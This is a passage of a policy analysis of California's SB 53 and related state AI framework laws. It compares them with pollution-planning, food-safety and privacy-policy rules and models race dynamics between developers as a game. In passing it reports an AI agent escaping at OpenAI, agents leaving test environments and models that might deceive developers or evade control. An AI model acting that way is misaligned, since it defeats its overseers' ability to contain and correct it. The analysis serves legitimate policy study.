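Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) includes only favorable reactions, but it draws on two pieces from the governor's office. Some supporters wanted faster action, including AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, which urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use existing powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises" and promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

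The main objections come from earlier arguments about similar rules. The American Enterprise Institute's argument that AI changes too fast for prescriptive standards applies directly to a state baseline. Ziosi and colleagues, writing eight days before the report appeared, wrote that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late can leave people exposed to serious risks. They saw SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before deciding. But they also wanted California to strengthen outside evaluation, obtain more information about serious incidents and respond to recursive self-improvement, so they identified several of the same gaps as the report.

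Cost is a stronger objection here than it was to OpenAI's amendments. If the baseline applied to all AI companies, a start-up with ten employees might have to pay for independent testing at every stage of its work. Exempting small companies would reduce the burden but revive Newsom's 2024 complaint that a law aimed at the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones. Standards that varied with a model's abilities would help with both problems, though someone would have to measure those abilities first.

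The state may also struggle to find enough qualified testers. Legislators delayed the audits in SB 53's draft until 2030 for the same reason, and the November plan would require much more than a yearly audit.

The emergency powers raise practical difficulties. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has published. Shutting down a widely used model could also harm hospitals or businesses that depend on it, so officials would need a clear standard for what counts as an emergency. Defining recursive self-improvement for the proposed cap would be even harder. If the cap covered only models that design their successors "without human input", a company might avoid it by having an employee approve each design.

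Congress could also block most of these measures, since the House draft that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years would probably cover them. Kuang reported that President Trump remained committed to speeding up AI development and had dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". The companies' position was also inconsistent. About a month after OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, according to WilmerHale, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favored self-regulation.

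## Older laws that bind companies to their own plans and policies

California's November 2026 report recommended that the state set safety standards for AI developers and that developers keep writing and following their own frameworks. Lawmakers made similar choices decades ago for factories, food processors and websites, and researchers have since measured some of the results. Factories and food processors that had to write plans generally reduced harm, though the gains did not always last. Privacy policies, which are the most similar to safety frameworks, have a worse record.

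### Factories that had to plan

During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Massachusetts passed its law in 1989. *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (2010) explains that factories there that use large quantities of listed chemicals must report to the state each year, pay a fee, and write a plan every two years. A planner trained and certified by the state must approve the plan.

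Under the Massachusetts law, MassDEP, the state's environmental agency, can penalize a company for failing to report, plan or pay. The law sets no emissions limit and prescribes no equipment. It is weaker than SB 53 in that it does not require a factory to carry out its plan.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether such laws reduced pollution. The study used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in toxic releases at plants that had to plan with changes at plants in other states. Releases fell further at the plants that had to plan, by roughly 30 percent, and those plants were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. But the difference had faded after about six years.

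Bennear earlier estimated the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants elsewhere, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. Figures like this call for caution, partly because the states with planning laws had lower releases before those laws took effect, as Speir notes in *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book that included Bennear's earlier work. Comparing changes instead of levels deals with part of this problem, but states willing to pass such laws may also have had factories that were about to clean up anyway. The companies also reported the data themselves.

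Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller effect using different methods. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that state pollution-prevention programs reduced an average plant's yearly releases by 11 to 15 percent. These programs included seminars, grants and telephone advice, so the study did not directly test mandatory planning. They also found that filing fees and penalties for not reporting affected only the chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

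Factories that had to write a plan polluted less, even though they could then ignore the plan. Coglianese and Nash's explanation is that firms overlook some changes that would save them money, because looking for them takes time. A factory that has to study its use of solvents may discover that it is wasting them, and it will then usually fix the problem without being told to. This might also explain why the effect faded, since a factory would make the cheapest improvements first.

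AI developers are less likely to find savings of this kind. If Alder tests a model and finds that it can help an amateur make a virus, Alder needs four more months to build a filter. Some safety work pays for itself, because customers want a model that follows instructions. But a test that reveals a catastrophic risk usually gives the company a reason to spend money or delay a release, and SB 53's duty to comply matters most when the company does not want to do either.

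Coglianese and Nash thought planning rules should be used more but were unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main means of environmental protection. They also summarized a discussion among scholars and officials, many of whom doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make large investments. Speir describes a study of 14 pulp mills, which found that the largest improvements came when governments periodically tightened their standards.

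A federal rule on chemical accidents may be the planning rule closest in purpose to SB 53. It requires chemical plants to plan for the hazards at their sites, describe worst-case releases and report accidents. In 2007, Speir considered it an open question whether the rule had improved safety, even though researchers could study nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 plants. Researchers evaluating SB 53 will have far fewer companies to study and may have no catastrophes to count.

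### Food plants and the Salmonella standard

Food regulators combined companies' self-written plans with firmer requirements. Under the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) system, a food processor writes a plan that identifies the steps at which contamination could enter or be removed and sets limits for those steps. The processor checks that it stays within the limits, and government inspectors check the plan.

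The U.S. Department of Agriculture adopted HACCP for meat and poultry in 1996, in a rule that also required written sanitation procedures and regular microbial testing at slaughterhouses (Federal Register, 1996). The rule set maximum levels of Salmonella contamination for slaughterhouses and for plants producing raw ground meat, so a plant could follow its own plan perfectly and still exceed the government's Salmonella limit.

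The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service explained that it chose Salmonella because that was the most common bacterial cause of foodborne illness and occurred often enough to detect and monitor (FSIS (1997)). The service could learn that a plant's controls were failing without waiting for an outbreak.

Salmonella on broiler chickens decreased by 56 percent between 1995 and 2000, according to a 2012 study by Williams and Ebel cited in Food Safety News' *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction*. The study also estimated that the rule had reduced chicken-related illnesses by 190,000 over about the same period. But Ollinger and Bovay (2015) found no evidence of further improvement after 2000. The standard for chicken was still based on 1996 contamination levels, so a plant that had met it had no regulatory reason to do better.

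The rule's contribution to the early decline is hard to measure because the rule applied to every meat and poultry plant, so there was no unregulated group for comparison. *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety* attributed about a third of the reduction in positive Salmonella samples to process regulation and about two-thirds to actions managers chose themselves. But in about a quarter of plants, regulation accounted for at least half of the control over contamination. This is roughly what one would expect if the rule mattered most to the companies that would have done the least without it.

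Critics also argued that contamination of chicken had fallen by about 60 percent with no change in the national rate of human salmonellosis, according to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*. The Food Safety and Inspection Service replied that illness from other foods might have increased and hidden the benefit. That is possible, but the service later acknowledged, in a report covered by Food Safety Magazine, that reduced contamination of poultry had not led to fewer illnesses from poultry. A sensible indicator can therefore improve without a reduction in the harm the regulator cares about.

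The evidence for fruit juice is better. The Food and Drug Administration required juice processors to write HACCP plans and to reduce the most relevant germ 100,000-fold. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used national outbreak data from 1998 to 2008 to compare illness before and after the rule. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favorably with its costs.

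A mandatory plan is useful only if the company knows, or can find out, how to control the danger. Seafood processors, for example, had to write HACCP plans, but the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, by a critic of the rules, argues that the plans could not help with oysters that people eat raw, because processors had no step at which they could remove the contamination. It reports that illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011.

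Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, repeatedly failed the meat rule's Salmonella tests, and the government tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not do this on the basis of the Salmonella standard alone, because the law only allowed it to act against insanitary conditions in the plant, and the bacteria might have already been in the meat that Supreme Beef bought. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) argues that the ruling weakened the government's power to enforce its food-safety rules.

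New York's AI office could face a similar challenge if it tried to regulate the quality of safeguards. Minimum standards are safer from such challenges when the legislature clearly authorizes them.

### Privacy policies

California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 has nearly the same structure as SB 53. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. The policy must include the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of third parties it may share that information with. A company violates the act if it breaks its own policy, either knowingly and willfully or negligently and materially. SB 53 is stricter on this point, because its duty to comply doesn't depend on whether the company was careless.

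The 2003 act does not restrict what a site may collect or sell. A site could comply whether it promised never to share a visitor's address or reserved the right to share nearly everything, but only in the first case would it have made a promise it could break.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already enforcing privacy promises by then. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the commission treats a false statement in a privacy policy as deception. It brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, against the web-hosting company GeoCities. Under this approach alone, a company was safest having no policy at all. California's act removed that option, much as SB 53 prevents a large AI developer from avoiding liability by withdrawing its framework.

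The FTC also limited how companies could change their promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had promised not to share customers' personal information. It later rented the information to marketers and revised its policy to permit this. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. The company could still change its policy for future customers.

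SB 53 has no comparable rule. When Alder deletes its filter promise on April 1, the change applies to a model it has already trained. The Gateway case also depended on identifiable customers who had handed over information under the old terms. Few people rely on an AI framework so directly, and the people a weaker framework endangers may never have used the model.

Even a vague privacy promise could expose a company to legal action. The hotel company Wyndham told customers that it used "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect their data. After hackers broke into its systems three times, the FTC alleged that it had stored card details in readable text and used easily guessed passwords. Wyndham failed to get the case dismissed and settled in 2015. Accepted security practices helped define "commercially reasonable", and the break-ins provided evidence against Wyndham. OpenAI's promise of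 "appropriate" safeguards would be easier to enforce if the AI industry had similarly established practices.

Such cases have produced little case law, however. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, found that nearly all of the commission's privacy cases had ended in settlements, which companies and their lawyers studied as if they were precedents. SB 53 relies on courts to decide how clear a framework must be, but they may never do so if developers prefer to settle.

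### What happened to the policies

Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected more than a million English-language privacy policies from over 130,000 websites, covering two decades. Over that period, the typical policy doubled in length, and its reading level rose by a full school grade. The researchers also compared the policies with earlier measurements of what websites did and found that the policies consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies and the outside companies involved.

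These findings fit the prediction that firms will protect themselves by promising little, but they do not prove it. A policy may be long because the business is complicated, and later privacy laws required more disclosures. California's act also applied to almost any American site with visitors from the state, which left no good comparison group. The missing disclosures are more troubling, because they show that a duty to publish and comply did not reliably produce accurate documents.

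Detailed legal requirements seem to have helped somewhat. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, specifies much more of what companies must disclose and also limits what they may do with personal data. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,278 policies from before and after the regulation. The later versions were much longer, but they covered more of the required subjects and were on average more specific. But some covered more subjects only by becoming vaguer about them.

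If California added an eleventh topic to SB 53's ten, Birch could respond in the same way, by adding a sentence that promises to consider it. New York's requirement for detail would address this problem better than a longer list, if the state enforces it.

AI frameworks have an advantage over privacy policies because people read them. McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site they visited. Only a few companies need an AI framework, and watchdogs such as the Midas Project study the frameworks closely. But even careful readers can't do much about a promise so weak that the company can't break it.

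### The free-speech objection

A developer could also argue that the state has no right to make it publish a framework at all. The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that prohibit it. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require a business to state uncontroversial facts about what it sells, such as the ingredients of a food, but much less tolerant of laws that require a company to express an opinion on a disputed question. To defend a law that compels opinion, the state must usually show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest, a test called strict scrutiny.

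*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. The reports had to explain whether and how a company defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how it handled content in them. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and California argued that it was only asking companies to be transparent about their own policies.

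The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the reporting requirements on these categories probably violated the First Amendment. It held that the reports were not ordinary commercial speech, because they went beyond the terms on which X offered its service and made the company take a position on controversial political questions. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny. It accepted that California had an interest in transparency but found the requirements broader than necessary. In February 2025 the state settled and agreed not to enforce them, but the duty to publish terms of service remained in force.

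SB 53 resembles AB 587 in some ways. It requires a company to write about subjects it might prefer to avoid, in a document that is not an advertisement. People also disagree publicly about how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, and a developer that thought such fears absurd could object to having to describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

The summaries of risk assessments in transparency reports may be the most vulnerable part. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce it. The court objected that this made businesses give opinions about harmful content and act as censors for the state. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give opinions about the dangers of its product.

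But the reasoning in both cases depended heavily on the reports being about other people's lawful speech. California was pressing companies to classify and perhaps remove political opinions or material that children might see. A framework under SB 53 mainly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the test results it produces are closer to facts about a product's safety. Most of the information in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and intended uses, is as uncontroversial as the information on a food label. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also easier to defend as compelling than its interest in learning how X defines hate speech.

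So the objection is serious but probably weaker against SB 53 than it was against AB 587. It would become stronger if a state required developers to report on political bias or misinformation. The EU's code of practice includes harmful manipulation among its four dangers, and an American law that copied this item would come closer to the problem in *X Corp.*

The duty to follow a framework regulates what a company does, so it could survive if a court struck down the duty to publish. Losing the duty to publish would still seriously weaken enforcement, because watchdogs could not check a company's conduct against a framework kept in the attorney general's files. A court might also see private reports to the state as compelled speech.

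Levi and colleagues, writing in July 2026, mention no free-speech challenge to the three framework laws. The companies best placed to sue have reasons not to, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI later asked California to strengthen it. xAI is more likely to sue. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law unconstitutionally compelled speech.

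### The conditions that AI safety lacks

In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that rules requiring companies to manage their own risks suit AI because its uses are too varied and change too quickly for fixed requirements. They support this partly with Bennear's pollution study and Minor and Parrett's juice study, but warn that good results are "never guaranteed". Their argument about variety is persuasive for AI as a whole, but less so for the state framework laws, which cover a few large companies building fairly similar models.

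Coglianese and Lazer recommended this kind of regulation partly for cases where the government struggles to measure results, but the studies that show it working come from cases where somebody could measure the results.

| | Factories | Meat and juice | Privacy policies | State AI framework laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable results | Pounds of chemicals released | Germs in samples, illnesses | Mostly hidden, except for breaches | Catastrophes are too rare to count |
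| Outside checks | Certified planners in Massachusetts | Government inspectors and laboratory tests | Investigations, often after complaints | Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Minimum contents | A plan to reduce toxic chemicals, with no required cut | Limits on germs, and sanitation rules for meat | A list of disclosures | Ten subjects, with no required level of safety |
| Company's own gain | Often saves materials | Keeps buyers and avoids outbreaks | Weaker promises leave more data to sell | Safety work may delay a release |

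AI regulators might partly solve the measurement problem as the meat inspectors did, by counting something that happens often. They could record how often outside testers get past a developer's filter or an agent leaves its test environment. Officials could then compare results from Alder and Birch, even if their frameworks contained different commitments. Regulators would need to update the standard regularly, since the one for chicken stayed at its 1996 level while progress stalled. They would also need to check it against actual harm, which is difficult when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened.

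Inspection would be easier to provide, but it is expensive. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes offshore drilling in the United States, where companies run their own safety management systems and must also follow detailed government rules on wells and equipment. The federal regulator had about 120 inspectors, who carried out more than 20,000 inspections in 2016. It visited active mobile rigs every month. No American state has a comparable inspectorate for AI. The EU's AI Office can test models itself, but with a much smaller staff.

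States could fairly quickly write minimum contents for safety frameworks into law, as California's November report proposes, but reliable controls are harder to legislate. A juice processor can pasteurize its product, and Alder can build a filter and pay testers to attack it. No one yet has a treatment as dependable as pasteurization for a model that might deceive its developer or evade its control. Some parts of a safety framework may therefore be closer to a food-safety plan for raw oysters, which usually get no such treatment.

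## Whether binding self-written frameworks slow a race

Factories that had to write pollution plans often saved money by acting on them. An AI developer that keeps a strict safety promise is more likely to lose money, because a rival may sell a similar model while the developer waits. A law can punish the developer for breaking the promise, but the developer can avoid punishment by never making it. A simple game between two companies shows how these effects interact.

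### Two companies, two decisions

First, Alder and Birch each write a framework. In a strict framework, a company promises not to release a model above the biological threshold without a working filter, while in a weak one it promises only to consider appropriate safeguards. In March, both companies find that their new models are above the threshold and that neither will have a working filter until July. Each then decides whether to follow its framework. A company with a strict framework has to wait until July to comply, but one with a weak framework can release in April and still comply.

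Their choices depend on three amounts. The cost of delay is the money a company loses by waiting. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The gain from trust is the value of the customers, employees and goodwill that a strict framework attracts. Suppose these are the same for both companies:

- Waiting costs a company $200 million if its rival releases in April, but only $40 million if the rival waits too.
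- A company that releases in April while its rival waits gains $120 million.
- A strict framework brings in $30 million of trust when the company publishes it, and another $50 million if the company follows it.

The table gives Alder's result in millions of dollars. Zero is the result when both companies have weak frameworks and release in April.

| Alder's choices | Birch releases in April | Birch waits until July |
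|---|---|---|
| Strict framework, followed | −120 | +40 |
| Strict framework, broken, no penalty | +30 | +150 |
| Strict framework, broken, expected penalty of $200 million | −170 | −50 |
| Weak framework, followed | 0 | +120 |

Without a law, Alder does best by publishing a strict framework and breaking it, whatever Birch does. Birch has the same incentive, so both companies publish strict frameworks, break them, and release in April.

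With the expected penalty of $200 million added, a company with a strict framework will follow it, because it would lose $120 million instead of $170 million, or gain $40 million instead of losing $50 million. Any expected penalty above $150 million would be enough, because breaking the promise saves at most $200 million in delay costs and loses $50 million in trust.

But Alder can foresee all this when it writes the framework. If Birch releases in April, a strict framework will cost Alder $120 million and a weak one will cost it nothing. If Birch waits, Alder will earn $40 million with a strict framework and $120 million with a weak one. So Alder writes a weak framework, Birch does the same, and both release in April without a filter.

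The penalty makes both companies keep their promises, but the public is no safer. It also makes strict promises more expensive. Against a rival that releases in April, Alder would have earned $30 million by publishing a strict framework it could break without penalty, but now it would lose $120 million. Both companies would have preferred to write strict frameworks and wait, which would have earned them $40 million each. A minimum standard that ruled out weak frameworks, backed by the same penalty, would have produced that result.

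The law might also increase the gain from trust, because customers have more reason to believe a promise that a court can enforce. If that gain rose from $80 million to $180 million, Alder would do better by matching a strict framework from Birch than by undercutting it, but it would still lose by being strict alone. Each company's choice would then depend on what it expected the other to do. If the gain rose above $200 million, Alder would write a strict framework whatever Birch did. Much of the case for binding frameworks therefore depends on how much people will pay for a believable promise.

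SB 53 also lets Alder amend its framework just before the release. Suppose amending it costs Alder $10 million in embarrassment, as well as the $50 million of trust it would have earned by waiting. Alder would end up with $20 million if Birch released in April and $140 million if Birch waited. In each case, that is more than it would get by starting with a weak framework, so it would publish a strict one and amend it when the time came. The complaint that the law drives companies to write weak rules therefore doesn't hold when amendment is easy, but only because companies can then abandon strict rules with little harm to themselves. A long notice period for amendments would make strict promises binding again, but it would also give companies a reason to avoid making them.

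The game leaves out several things that would change its numbers. Managers may care about preventing a catastrophe, and companies that will compete for years can reward restraint or retaliate against cheating. Companies also write their frameworks before they know how long a filter will take. Even with these things included, a company would still choose the promise that the state later enforces.

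### Eight minutes of sales

The real fine is much smaller than the one in the example. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so about eight minutes of revenue would cover the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic would need to earn it |
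|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| One first violation in each of the three states | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| SB 53, if a court counted 90 daily violations | $90 million | 12 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of a year's turnover at this rate | About $2 billion | 11 days |

The maximum penalty is fixed at $1 million, so it is largest relative to revenue for the smallest companies that must have a framework. Those companies have revenue of just over $500 million a year and would take more than 17 hours to earn $1 million.

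If a six-week delay cost Anthropic only 1 percent of its sales over that time, it would lose about $78 million. California would have to win the maximum fine for 78 violations to match that loss. If Anthropic thought the state had a one-in-four chance of winning, the state would have to pursue about 310 violations for the expected fines to match it.

In the game, if Birch released in April and the expected penalty were $1 million, Alder would be left with $29 million if it broke a strict framework and released too, but would lose $120 million if it waited. The fine alone would not secure even the second decision, and it would give Alder little reason to write a weak framework. If companies are still cautious about what they put in their binding documents, as Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be, they are probably worried about more than the fine.

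### Other costs of breaking a promise

A company that breaks its framework may also lose customers, but only if they learn about the breach and agree that it happened. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute depended on a table entry that few customers had probably read. Business customers with safety terms in their contracts would have a more direct reason to react.

Investors could matter more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. A listed company that misleads shareholders about its safety work risks a lawsuit whose damages could far exceed $1 million. Investors also don't necessarily object to caution. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose about 8 percent in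 early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders punish a delay of this length.

Employees may have the most influence, because they are the most likely to know about a breach and are hard to replace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which could give other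 companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

Unlike the fine, these costs can affect how strong a framework a developer writes, as well as whether the developer follows it. A researcher can refuse to work at Birch because its framework is weak, even though the attorney general cannot fine the company for that.

### Can anything make a weak framework costly?

Defenders of these laws have several replies to the objection that the laws reward weak promises, but each reply depends on conditions that the laws only partly provide.

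The required topics stop a company from leaving out a danger altogether. But Cedar can cover all ten of SB 53's topics and still set a biological threshold that no current model could cross. The list can do more only if someone has the power to reject an answer as inadequate. New York's office might acquire that power through its rules, but in California a court would have to decide whether an answer was adequate.

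Publication also lets people compare frameworks. This helps if the documents use similar enough terms for readers to rank them, and if the readers control something the company wants, as safety researchers looking for jobs and large customers do more than the general public. At least one company must also have a strict framework, or Birch will look normal. Amodei calls the resulting competition over safety a "Race to the Top" and says it works best when the most responsible company is also the leading one. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", doubts that the competition over safety is worth the added speed.

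Under SB 53, a company that weakens its framework must publish its reasons. But this embarrasses the company only if readers find the reasons unconvincing, and many may accept "our rival was about to release." Anthropic openly cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and it has not restored the promise. The requirement would have more effect if companies had to publish their reasons well before the change, so that employees, customers and officials could object before it was made.

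A weak framework might also hurt a company in a negligence case, where an injured person claims that the company failed to take reasonable care. American courts often let juries consider a company's own safety rules and the practices of similar companies. If Birch's model helped someone release a virus, the victims could point to Alder's framework as evidence that a filter was a reasonable precaution. They would still have to prove that a filter would probably have prevented the harm, and Birch might not be able to pay for a catastrophe. If every developer had a weak framework, the industry's practices would help Birch's defense instead.

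Lawsuits can also discourage strict promises. If Alder released a model without the filter, victims could use its rule against it, though some courts have excluded companies' internal rules as evidence, partly to avoid penalizing careful companies. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability. That would at least stop Birch from citing compliance with its weak framework as a complete defense. Both writers think liability is necessary but not enough.

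The most convincing reply is that weak frameworks give lawmakers evidence for setting minimum standards later. If Birch publishes an empty promise and then releases a dangerous model, legislators can see what the law failed to prevent. A company that expects them to respond with minimum standards may write a stricter framework so that the state doesn't write one for it. This reply works only if the law reveals the important facts and the legislature acts on them in time.

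Anthropic's change of position shows both the appeal and the weakness of this reply. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company supported transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. His main evidence was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

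SB 53 seems to have produced little of the evidence that has influenced the debate. The public learned about the Hugging Face hack from the two companies' own announcements, not from a report the law required. The legislature has also been slow compared with the technology. Nearly 14 months passed between Newsom signing SB 53 and his agencies recommending minimum standards, which the new governor plans to take up in January 2027. Amodei worried in June that early policy actions were already "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

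### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also write an exception into a strict framework. Suppose Alder promises to wait for the filter unless a rival releases a similar model without one. If Birch releases such a model on April 1, Alder can release its own without the filter on April 2 and still comply with its framework. An auditor in Illinois would find no deviation, and California would have no broken promise to penalize. Alder would only have to be honest about its tests and safeguards.

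In a race between two companies, however, such a competitor clause could help. Suppose both frameworks contain it, and the expected penalty is again $200 million. Birch can no longer gain $120 million by switching to a weak framework and releasing early, because Alder will immediately release too. Both would then lose the $40 million they could have earned by waiting together. Each company may be willing to promise to wait if the other does, even when neither would promise to wait alone.

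A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a model with weaker ones can slow a race only under three conditions, which are hard to meet in practice. Only an actual release should trigger the clause, since otherwise each company could act on a rumor about the other. An outside party should confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker. And every company able to build such a model must be part of the arrangement, because one release would free all the others. With five developers, for example, the least careful one could set the standard for everybody.

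The clauses companies have written generally leave these judgments to the company, and SB 53 does not require a regulator to confirm them. A state could require a company to publish its evidence and wait for an official to check it before relaxing a safeguard. That would preserve the useful part of the clause, but the state would need a regulator able to compare two companies' safeguards within days.

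### Companies outside the laws

Some of the companies that could trigger a competitor clause aren't legally required to have a framework, because they fall below the revenue or computing threshold. Their models could still be as capable as Alder's. A foreign company that offers its model in California may be covered, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a developer that had no American business and put its model's weights online.

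The Next Web reported in August that open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Alder's three-month delay would fit within that lead, so foreign competition is a poor excuse for refusing to wait for the filter. The delay could protect the public for a while if nobody else released an equally capable model without a filter.

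Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland wants to pause AI research and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about the time needed, no state law can provide it, however strict the frameworks.

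### Gather evidence first, or set standards now?

A minimum standard looks like the obvious solution in the game because every player is assumed to know the right safeguard. The Carnegie Endowment's case for "trust but verify" starts from the fact that lawmakers often don't know it. If a state ordered every developer to install a filter that did not work, they would all bear the cost and the public would gain nothing. Ziosi and colleagues argue that SB 53 lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that government can check.

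Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say it should not be the last. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the governor's original three experts and a member of the writing group, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, from the advisory group, has since joined OpenAI. The law covers both companies. These moves don't make the argument for trusting companies wrong, but that argument suits both employers.

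The American Enterprise Institute takes a similar position from a more market-friendly perspective. It argues that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments without requiring officials to keep up with the technology. This argument is strongest when a company has already made a useful commitment that it might drop under pressure, and has little force if it hasn't.

Critics such as ARI object that SB 53's "trust but verify" approach includes very little verification, since the law has no systematic way to check compliance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and calls an outright race between a few unrestrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Lifland thinks the government should be able to block dangerous training and releases. He expects such decisions to involve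 contested judgments and "many huge problems", but still prefers them to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

Some people think even the present laws go too far. CSIS describes how the Trump administration has redirected federal policy toward deregulation so that the United States will win the global AI race. The general worry, which Amodei's June essay expresses well, is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated tradeoffs and so write rules that are both burdensome and ineffective. Delay can also harm people who need the technology. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

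That concern matters when a state decides how long to hold back a useful model. It is less persuasive against SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "very light-touch". The law doesn't require a company to delay a release unless the company has promised to. The lack of knowledge is also a better argument against setting every standard now than against setting a few. For example, officials can require a developer to isolate its hacking tests without knowing how to control a superintelligent model.

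### What AI companies now ask for

Many people at the leading companies think no developer can safely slow down alone for long. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said the world lacked the tools for a slowdown and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

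In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could admit embedded evaluators on its own, which it has since done, but that common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require developers to coordinate. He added that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. This is presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Two companies that both wanted to wait might therefore need a law before they could safely agree to do so.

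Amodei's November essay proposes such a law. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, and the government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a waiting period of only 14 days. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

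The difference between 14 days and 60 gives a rough idea of how much more Anthropic is willing to do if its rivals must do it too, though a company might also try a short period first for practical reasons. The voluntary steps also show that race pressure does not rule out all restraint. Amodei called the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

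Both are leading companies. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought only the leaders were in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

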